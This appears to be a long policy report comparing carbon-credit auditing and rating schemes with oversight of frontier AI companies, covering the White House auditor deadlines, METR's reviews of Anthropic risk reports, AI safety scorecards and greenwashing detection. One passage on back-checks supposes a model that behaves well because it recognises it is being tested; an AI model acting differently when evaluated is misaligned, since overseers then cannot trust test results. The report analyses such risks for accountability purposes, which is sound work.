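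The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
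| **31 January 2027** | Adopt minimum internal standards for its controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |
| **No date** | Have the auditor finish or report |

A company could therefore hire an auditor in December, meet every deadline and still have no audit a year later. The wording on the board committee is also loose, because the companies only "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

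The order of the deadlines may also cause trouble. The auditor arrives a month before the company needs to have any minimum standards. A company short of time might ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

The Accord does not establish who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could both comply with it, one through a thorough investigation and the other through a narrow review by a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai's preferred remedy, accreditation, calls for caution because Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and an accreditation rule could bring it business.

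As in the carbon market, a company under the Accord can choose its auditor, negotiate the fee, set the scope and drop the firm after a harsh report. None of the four layers requires a public report, so outsiders might never learn what the auditor found.

The phrase "operating as intended" may matter more than any of this, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose one control is for an employee to read 1% of its AI agents' logs every week. If the auditor confirms that the employee does so, the control passes, whatever is in the other 99%. Cullenward described the same weakness in carbon audits, where lax rules can make careful verification worthless.

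### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and these reviews are the best record of how outside review works at a leading AI company. They differ in how much METR saw and how much it could tell the public.

In October 2026 METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Misalignment here means the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but did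 not change its conclusions.

The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed why the reviewers thought the risk was low, which matters more than the agreement because the models' limits will not last.

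The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A second set of reviews followed on 5 November, with far more access for METR. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not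 discuss.

One of those conclusions was uncomfortable for Anthropic, and a company would be unlikely to volunteer it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had also reached an unfavourable verdict earlier in the year, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's February report had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. As Anthropic revised its report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed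 after the company responded.

These reviews show that an outside evaluator can criticise a leading AI company in public and still get access later, though the next evaluator might not. Anthropic decided what METR could see and could redact what METR wrote, and a company that dislikes a review can offer less access next time. An evaluator that takes no money from a company still depends on it for access, much as a carbon auditor depends on a developer for fees.

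METR's reviews also became less open as its access grew. In October it saw little beyond the risk report and published its review without redactions. In November it saw far more but had to leave out most of its best evidence. The redactions may well have been justified, since details about faster AI research could help a less careful company. But the public can't judge whether they were, and has to trust METR's account of evidence that hasn't been published.

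Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future work to differ, because Anthropic has since announced a new policy on independent evaluators. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the company's rules on redaction and on the review of such reports. Anthropic therefore still writes the terms for outside reviews of itself, even if those terms improve.

### Levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week with a company's documents to a year with access to its internal systems. A current proposal would grade frontier AI audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), so that readers know what each audit can and can't establish. The four levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in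 general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The proposal also calls for audits of whole companies, including how they use models internally, protect their information and make decisions about safety. These audits would cover models that a company runs internally but has not released, which an audit of products alone would miss.

Labeling each of METR's reviews with a level would make them easier to interpret. In its October review, METR could test whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence in its report, but not whether that evidence was accurate or complete. In its November review, METR could examine the evidence in more depth. Without labels, a newspaper might describe both reviews as independent audits that found the risk to be low.

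Carbon auditing has had assurance levels for years. Verra's standard requires auditors to reach "reasonable" assurance, the higher of the two levels auditors commonly use. Over-credited projects still passed, because the auditors were assuring buyers only that the projects had followed the rules. A high level of assurance about a weak standard is worth little, so an AI audit should state both its assurance level and the standard the auditor applied.

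Accountants are moving into this work too. Desai reports that the AICPA, their American professional body, and a company called AIUC recently announced a joint offering. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's data controls, with a certificate for AI agents that requires technical retesting every quarter. Few firms have both an accountant's skill at testing whether a company follows its procedures and an AI evaluator's knowledge of how a model might get around them. Quarterly retesting also suits products that change several times a year.

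The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on independent verification. A law could settle who counts as independent and what happens to a company that refuses an audit. According to the assurance proposal, its success depends on credible oversight of the auditors, clear liability rules and many more auditors than there are now.

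### Which parts of the Gujarat scheme could work for AI?

The fixed fee from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Suppose a full audit costs $4 million a year. The six signatories would together pay $24 million a year into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue. The fund would pay each auditor the same amount whatever the audit found. The $24 million is a small sum for companies of their size. The fee has to be high enough to pay for real work, since an auditor on a low fixed fee could profit by doing very little.

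Deciding who runs the fund would be harder. An industry body would be a poor choice because all six companies, though competitors, would benefit from lenient auditors. In Gujarat the economists ran the scheme with a regulator that wanted accurate reports. A government agency could run the AI fund, as could a foundation whose board has no ties to the companies.

Random assignment is difficult when few auditors are qualified. Suppose only eight firms can do the work, and three have conflicts because they advise the company or hold its shares. A draw among the other five would still prevent the company from picking the most lenient one. If only two firms were left, the company would have an even chance of getting the one it prefers. Specialisation makes the problem worse, because a firm good at testing for biological risks may know little about computer security. The fund could hold a separate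 draw for each part of the audit, which would also bring in small specialist firms that can't audit a whole company.

An auditor needs time to learn how a company's systems work, so drawing a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort. A non-renewable three-year term would be a reasonable compromise, because the auditor would have time to learn but no future contract with that company to protect. The company could object to an auditor because of a documented conflict of interest, but not because the auditor had been strict with other companies.

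Secrecy is a better objection to random assignment than the shortage of auditors. A firm that moves from one AI company to the next carries knowledge of each, and Anthropic's redactions in November show how seriously it takes that risk. Auditors could work only on the company's premises and computers, and wait a year or two before auditing a competitor. But with only eight firms for six companies, waiting periods might leave nobody to assign. Until there are more auditors, it may be better to assign them once and let them stay, and to rely more on back-checks.

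Back-checks suit AI better than they suit forests, because a second team can often repeat exactly what the first team did. It can rerun a test on the same version of a model, regrade a sample of the answers or recheck the access logs. It doesn't have to take confidential information off site, and it needs far fewer people than a full audit.

Rechecking a small random sample usually reveals widespread errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose an auditor approves 200 controls and is wrong about 20 of them. If a second team rechecks 20 controls at random, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If the auditor is wrong about only two, the chance is 19%. A single missed error might let someone steal the model weights, so the second team should recheck all of the most critical controls and a random sample of the rest.

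Back-checks also can't correct a mistake that both teams make. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, it will behave equally well when the second team repeats the test. The second team should therefore write some new tests as well as repeating old ones.

The same problem is more serious with bonuses for accuracy. Gujarat's auditors earned more for matching a physical measurement. But if AI auditors earned more for agreeing with a second team, each might guess what the other would conclude, and an auditor who noticed something unusual could lose money by reporting it. It would be better to pay no bonus for judgments such as whether a model's risk is low.

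A bonus could work where somebody already knows what the auditors should find. The fund might have a third group hide weaknesses in a copy of the company's systems, then pay auditors for each one they find and deduct money for false alarms. This would measure skill as well as honesty, though auditors might learn to look mainly for the kinds of weakness that people plant.

These measures would help only if the auditor could see the evidence and report it. Gujarat's auditors used their own instruments, whereas an AI auditor may see only what the company provides. The contract should therefore entitle the auditor to specific records, such as full test results and incident logs, and let it report any refusal. METR's November terms are a useful minimum for publication. Stronger terms would let a second reviewer with the same access decide on disputed redactions, and require the auditor to say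 whether the missing evidence makes the company look better or worse than the published text does.

Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the audit reports went to a regulator that could shut the plants down. Under the Accord, an AI company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. California could use accurate audits to enforce SB 53, its law on safety frameworks. But a company that expects its audit to be used in court has a reason to ask for a vague one, and the Accord lets it pick an auditor who will write one.

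## Rating schemes and what their scores measure

A buyer who doubts a carbon auditor can pay for a second opinion from firms such as BeZero, Calyx Global and Sylvera, which now rate carbon credits roughly as older agencies rate bonds. Research and campaign groups grade net-zero pledges, and several have begun to grade AI companies. A grade is much easier to use than an audit report, but it's often hard to tell whether a good grade reflects what a company does or only what it publishes.

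### Rating a carbon credit

A carbon rating is a judgement of how likely a credit is to represent a real tonne, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Rating the raters* (2023). Each rating firm has its own framework and its own scale of letters or tiers. Buyers need some signal of quality. *Global, robust and comparable digital carbon assets* (2024) describes a concern that carbon credits are becoming a "lemons market", in which buyers can't tell good credits from bad, some sellers flood the market with bad ones and trust breaks down.

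The rating firms sell their reports to prospective buyers, as Trellis' *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims* explains. They avoid the auditors' main conflict of interest, because a developer can't drop them after a harsh rating. But S&P Global's *Ratings agencies' roles in carbon removal technologies growing; shaping demand, pricing* (2025) reports that ratings now matter to developers as well as buyers. If raters came to depend on developers' fees, they would face the same pressure as the auditors.

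Ratings of the same project can differ widely. In 2023 the campaign group Carbon Market Watch commissioned a comparison of the three firms above and a smaller one, Renoster. Sylvera had given one Amazon forest-protection project a high rating, Tier 1, while BeZero had given it a C and Calyx a D. Sylvera replied that it was only three years into its work. The comparison covered only three projects, too few to show how often firms disagree this much.

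Perspectives Climate Group (2023), the consultancy that did the comparison, pointed to the lack of an agreed definition of a good credit. Two firms can also agree about a project but rate it differently if they combine its scores differently. Calyx Global (2026) scores additionality and over-crediting separately, and a high risk of either can pull down the whole rating. Suppose a project gets 9 out of 10 for additionality and 2 for over-crediting. A firm that averages the two gives it 5.5, and a firm that uses the lower score gives it 2. The second method suits carbon credits better, since a project can be additional and still be heavily over-credited.

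The firms also differ in what they count. Forliance's *Carbon Credit Ratings* explains that MSCI, a financial data company, includes benefits such as biodiversity in its main rating, while Sylvera scores them separately. A project that saves little carbon but protects a rare species could get a higher main rating from MSCI than from Sylvera for that reason alone.

### Do the ratings predict real reductions?

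Raters can show that better-rated credits sell for more. MSCI's *2025 State of Integrity in the Global Carbon-Credit Market* (2025) reports that its price index for high-integrity credits was more than four times as high as its low-integrity index, up from twice as high in 2024. MSCI compiled these figures about its own product. MSCI (2024), which had by then rated more than 4,000 projects, said that the link between integrity and price varied between individual projects.

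Even a close link between ratings and prices would show only that buyers trust the ratings. If buyers paid extra for any credit rated A, those credits would cost more even if the rater had assigned the As at random.

Tommy Ricketts, BeZero's chief executive, told S&P Global that a carbon credit resembles "a credit contract" more than a commodity, because "you can't observe it". This also makes carbon ratings hard to test. Anyone can check bond ratings by counting how many top-rated bonds defaulted, but a forest that a project saved looks the same as one that nobody was going to cut down.

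The best available test would check whether earlier ratings of forest projects matched the share of each project's credits that independent researchers found to be real. Even perfect ratings wouldn't match exactly, because the two evaluations of the same 26 projects agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement). If both evaluations were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, perfect ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.63 with either one.

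### The Integrity Council's label and the pledge trackers

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market is a nonprofit that relies largely on grants. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies*, it defines minimum criteria for a good credit and labels credits that meet them. It first approves the crediting programme, such as Verra's, and then the rulebooks for each type of project. Because it approves rules rather than individual projects, a developer can still earn the label with overly favourable figures. An excellent project also gets the same label as one that barely passes.

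In 2024, the council refused its label to the existing rulebooks for renewable energy, a category that made up about 40% of the credits sold in 2022. It did so even though it grew out of a taskforce set up to expand the market, an origin that might make it reluctant to fail a large part of that market. Working with McKinsey, the taskforce had estimated that sales of voluntary credits could reach $50 billion a year by 2030, but buyers spent only about $1 billion in 2025.

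Nonprofits and universities run the main assessments of net-zero pledges, so the companies don't pay for their grades. The Net Zero Tracker is a database that records what each pledge contains, and it supplied the data for the eight-question test that only 7% of large companies' targets passed. The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, by the NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch, covers far fewer companies but examines their plans closely. It grades transparency and integrity separately, which is useful because a company can be transparent about a weak plan.

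Neither assessment was designed to predict emissions. CDP's *Corporate Environmental Action Tracker* comes closer, because it assesses whether companies are on course to meet their targets. It covers nearly 12,000 companies that disclosed 18% of global emissions in 2022. Targets that are on track cover 6% of global emissions, or about a third of the emissions in the tracker. These figures depend on what companies report, and a company that stops reporting drops out of the tracker.

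### Why environmental and social ratings disagree

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records for much longer than ratings of carbon credits. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six agencies, including MSCI and S&P Global. The correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026), a paper on verifying emissions claims, calls this a "profound measurement gap".

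To find out where the disagreement came from, the economists sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common list of more than sixty categories. They could then separate three causes:

- **Scope.** One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- **Measurement.** Both agencies count labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits by employees.
- **Weight.** Both use the same measures, but one gives labour practices twice the importance.

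Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Suppose two agencies give a company 70 and 40 points out of 100. If that gap followed the average pattern, about 17 of the 30 points would come from measurement, 11 from scope and 2 from weight, so agreeing on the weights would leave most of the gap in place.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced how it measured particular categories. For example, an analyst who admires a company's climate policy may also rate its labour record generously. This effect makes a company's conduct look more consistent across categories than it is.

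Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every ESG rating agency use the same method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They also think the ratings contain useful information despite the noise. Berg (2025) suggests standardising what companies disclose and leaving raters free to interpret it. He expects disagreement to persist because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single outcome to predict. AI safety ratings also lack a single outcome to predict.

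### Scoring the White House commitments

Two members of Wang's team scored the White House promises by independently applying the thirty yes-or-no indicators to each of the sixteen signatories. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The average score is given as 54% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in its detailed results.

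Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish, but it also means the score mostly measures disclosure. They gave a company credit for constructive steps even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. For example, Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse.

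Companies' average score was lowest for protecting model weights, at 17%. The results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% matches the scores for each company. Three companies met two of the three security indicators, two met one and eleven met none, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points.

The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Many companies got full points because they made no audio or image models. The four points for this category are worth 13% of the total, so a company that made no such models and ignored every other promise would have scored as much as Apple, which does make them. It would have been better to leave out the indicators that didn't apply.

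Every indicator counts equally, so a promise with more indicators has more influence on the total. Public reporting has seven indicators and the security of model weights has three. A company that writes good reports but protects its model weights poorly can therefore score quite well.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes reports meant partly to help companies follow voluntary commitments, so its members may be safer, or they may only be better at documenting what they do. They are also the largest AI developers of the sixteen, with more staff to write such documents.

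### SaferAI's reading of the safety frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI rates safety frameworks on their wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers it moderately well and 100% if nothing is missing. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

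Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and nearly all scored zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet identified.

SaferAI acknowledges that these scores are low partly because its standard is high, so it also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That company would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, and companies could close much of that gap without any new science. The median company scores 20% on governance, while one that copied the best existing practices would score 75%.

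Stelling and colleagues warn that their method checks whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could earn points for defining a clear danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything. A company may also fail to follow its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. Grok 4 scored above the danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework on cyberattack tests. The final version of the framework, published that August, no longer contained those thresholds.

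Anthropic's score of 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has a conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and tries to judge much more than their policies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company 35 questions. Five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company by domain, though not every expert graded every domain, and they could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The index averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

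Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. OpenAI has a C in the summary table but a C+ in the text. Its score was 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. The index seems to round down, since Anthropic got a C+ with a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7). By that rule, OpenAI's grade is a C.

The overall score weights each domain equally. Recomputing it from the published letter grades gives slightly lower numbers for the top three companies, because letter grades are less precise than the scores they represent.

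| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Current harms | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Safety frameworks | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) |
| Existential safety | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) |
| Governance and accountability | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) |
| Information sharing | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) |
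| **Equal-weight average of the letters** | **2.55** | **2.10** | **1.95** |
| **Published score** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** |

The order stays the same, and no other choice of weights could reverse it on these letter grades, because Anthropic is level with or ahead of OpenAI in every domain, and OpenAI is level with or ahead of Google DeepMind. Before rounding, OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic on risk assessment, but that domain would have to count for more than half of the total to put OpenAI first.

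The order is less stable lower in the table. Z.ai ranks ahead of Alibaba Cloud on the published scores (0.88 to 0.87) but behind it on the letter grades (0.57 to 0.68).

Disagreement among the experts matters more than the weights, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Suppose four experts graded each domain, and their grades for a company typically varied by 0.7 points, about two-thirds of a letter grade. If their errors were unrelated, the margin of error on the gap between two companies would be about 0.4 points, slightly more than Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. The true margin may be smaller, since a strict expert is probably strict with everyone. The institute could settle this by publishing the spread of grades without names.

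The rater effect that Berg and colleagues found may also influence the experts' grades. The experts know which company they are grading, and some may grade it in several domains. Anthropic leads five of the six domains, which could be because it is better in each of them or because a good reputation raised its grades. To find out, the institute could assign each expert a single domain and remove company names from the evidence where possible.

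### The publisher's own views

The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its positions affect what the index counts. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could have good safety practices and still disagree with the ban.

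Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. If an expert weighted all ten indicators in the information-sharing domain equally, each could change a company's overall score by up to 0.07 points. A change of that size couldn't alter the top three, but it could easily decide the order of Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. If the whole domain is left out, the top three stay in the same order, with scores of 2.40, 1.98 and 1.80 calculated from their letter grades.

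Campaigners can still be careful researchers, and the companies have a far larger stake in the result. The institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it grades, chose outside experts to do the grading and publishes its evidence. But readers should consider the grades separately from the recommendations, which include restoring the unconditional pause promises that several companies have weakened.

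News coverage tends to omit these distinctions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the weakened pledges in its headline and reported the overall grades as a ranking. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more precise, stating that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

### Who has kept the Seoul promise to publish?

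The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to track. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By late 2025 twelve had published a framework.

SaferAI names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed but are on neither list. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still published nothing when the AI Safety Index collected its evidence in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

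The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also grades the content. In February 2025, just after the deadline, it reported in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that most of the original sixteen companies had failed to meet every part of the promise. The tracker's creator advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them one opinionated view. Counting documents is more objective but less informative, because Cohere, which SaferAI scored at 8%, counts the same as Anthropic.

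Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is much harder. The AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic and Meta have "substantially implemented" theirs, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still implementing theirs. For Anthropic, at least, this finding is based on the company's own answers to the survey. A company with a modest framework can also finish implementing it sooner.

### What each scorecard counts

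| Scorecard | Evidence | What it mostly measures | How it treats silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wang and colleagues** | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Disclosure of conduct | Zero |
| **SaferAI** | Safety frameworks only | Quality of the written policy | Zero |
| **AI Safety Index** | Publications, news, benchmarks and a survey | A mixture of all four: disclosure, policy, conduct and outcomes | Each expert decides |
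| **Seoul trackers** | Published frameworks | Whether a policy exists, sometimes its quality | A broken promise |

Outcomes carry little weight in any of the rating schemes. Only one of the Index's six domains, current harms, is mainly about outcomes, and it depends heavily on benchmarks. Grades in that domain also reflect lawsuits and reported incidents, which depend partly on how many people use a company's products. One of the experts called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

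Rating schemes sometimes rank the same companies differently because they measure different things. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that also counts safety research and other work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A buyer would learn little from SaferAI's ranking about which company does more safety research.

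Overall, though, the AI scorecards agree with each other more than the ESG agencies do. For the eight companies that both SaferAI and Wang and colleagues rated, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.85, though with so few companies the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.97. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that its index and SaferAI's ratings both placed Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

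This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that publish a lot score higher on both schemes. The scores could match perfectly for that reason even if neither measured safety correctly. The AI Safety Index also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, so the two schemes aren't fully independent. If three reviewers read the same company document and believe it, their agreement isn't further evidence that it's true.

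### Should silence score zero?

Wang and colleagues gave a zero both to companies whose documents fell short and to companies for which they found no document. They acknowledge that some companies may have kept promises without reporting it. Since most of the promises didn't require public reports, a company could keep nearly all of them and still get a low score.

Giving a company a zero where it discloses nothing rewards companies for publishing. Without that rule, a company with bad news could protect its score by saying nothing. The rule also saves reviewers from guessing. SaferAI defends its zeros by arguing that companies ought to publish the practices it looks for, since a framework is meant to let outsiders hold companies to it.

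A company's silence about a safety practice is weaker evidence that the practice is missing when publishing details would be risky. Suppose half of all companies guard their model weights well, and companies with poor security never publish evidence about it. If 60% of the well-guarded companies publish some evidence, a silent company has only a 29% chance of being well guarded. If only 10% publish because the rest fear helping thieves, the chance is 47%, close to the 50% a reviewer would have assumed anyway. Scoring a silent company zero is therefore a reasonable guess in the first case but close to meaningless in the second.

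Security details are the best example of information worth keeping secret, because they could help someone get past a company's defences. But companies can often reveal that a safeguard exists without explaining how it works. Anthropic was the only company that Wang and colleagues found to have disclosed a programme against insider threats, and the disclosure gave thieves very little useful information. At least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that others could publish more without much risk.

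The AI Safety Index doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. This avoids penalizing companies that withhold the figure out of caution, but it also means that a company with terrible security loses no points, even though a single theft of its weights could make many of its other safeguards useless.

A lack of disclosure also means different things in different countries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledges that it scored Chinese companies on norms, such as self-governance and sharing information, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The 2026 edition gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules to help with this, but they still disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed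 out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F, while Alibaba Cloud, which had a documented case of retaliation, got a D-.

A fairer rule would depend on what the company promised. Where it promised to publish something, as in Seoul, and didn't, it broke the promise and should score zero on that indicator. Where it made no such promise, reviewers should record the answer as unknown and report how much they could check. If a company meets 15 of 30 indicators, fails 5 and is silent on 10, its score could be anywhere from 50% to 83%. A single figure of 50% wouldn't distinguish it from a company that reviewers know failed 15.

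Reporting a score as a range also gives the company a reason to disclose more, particularly if customers judge it by the lower figure. If it can't safely publish the details of a safeguard, it can show them to an independent auditor who reports only whether the safeguard is in place. A company with good security could then raise its score without publishing details that would help thieves, provided it can't choose the auditor itself. SaferAI already gives credit for outside checks on some criteria.

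## Detecting misleading claims in company texts

Wang and colleagues could read sixteen AI companies' documents themselves. Climate researchers face thousands of annual reports, so they train software to look for greenwashing, the practice of making a company seem greener than it is. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Greenwashing*, reviewed 61 works on how to do this. Together, the methods form a sequence of four steps:

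1. Find the passages about climate.
2. Sort them into commitments ("We will cut our factories' emissions by 30% by 2030"), actions ("We replaced the boilers at twelve factories") and outcomes ("Our factories emitted 8% less than last year").
3. Rate how specific each passage is. "We are on a journey to a greener future" would rate badly.
4. Compare the results with outside data, such as emissions records or news reports.

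The best models for finding climate passages score above 90% on test collections, but these scores can overstate how well the models work on company reports. Researchers often fill test collections with roughly equal amounts of climate and other text, whereas only 5% of the text in one set of bank reports was relevant. Suppose a program recognises 90% of climate passages and correctly rejects 90% of the rest. In a report with 1,000 passages, 50 of them about climate, it finds 45 of the climate passages and wrongly picks out 95 others, so about two-thirds of what it passes to the next step is irrelevant.

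Rating specificity is much harder. In the best-known training set, a paragraph counts as specific if it gives clear, tangible details about the company's own goals or actions. The people who labelled the paragraphs agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce (0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model trained on their labels scored 77% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while a program that only counts words scored 75%.

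### The cheap-talk index

That training set comes from Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*. They used ClimateBERT, a language model with extra training on about two million paragraphs of climate news, research abstracts and company reports. For each annual report, they calculated

cheap-talk index = vague commitments ÷ all commitments

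If 24 of a report's 40 paragraphs with commitments are vague, its index is 60%. Commitments here include actions the company has already taken, so the index does not distinguish those actions from promises.

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, by companies in the MSCI World index of large listed firms. They found that:

- Companies that publicly backed the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), a set of reporting guidelines, scored 3 to 4 points higher in the main comparisons, meaning they were vaguer. The difference was less certain after 2017.
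- Companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, an investor campaign, scored about 4 to 6 points lower.
- Companies that had announced a target through the SBTi were no more specific than others.
- Companies with more bad environmental news had more cheap talk, and companies with more cheap talk later had more bad news.

They also conclude that companies with more cheap talk increase their emissions more, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Over the whole period, they found no significant link. From 2017 to 2020, a higher index went with faster growth in total emissions, but this total includes scope 3, which companies often have to estimate. For scopes 1 and 2 alone, the link was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

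The result for Climate Action 100+ is encouraging, but the campaign chose which companies to target, and those companies may also have been under pressure from other investors and journalists.

*Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) compares companies' climate talk directly with their emissions. One of its measures divides the change in a company's emissions by the change in how much its managers talk about climate. The results range from about −40 million to 2.6 million, because dividing by a tiny change in talk gives an enormous number. The study's main index ranges only from about −1.1 to 1.5. A reviewer comparing AI companies' words with their conduct should probably report the two side by side rather than as a ratio.

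### What a company leaves out

A company can also mislead people with specific, true statements if it leaves out the worst facts. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a paper they later published with a third researcher, Zhou, measure this as

selective disclosure = share of indicators disclosed − share of damage disclosed

In one example, a railroad emits 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A score above zero means the company has mostly disclosed its less harmful pollution. The lowest possible score, close to −1, goes to a company that publishes figures only for its few most harmful pollutants.

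They applied the measure to 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. The more damaging companies were less selective in what they disclosed, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny.

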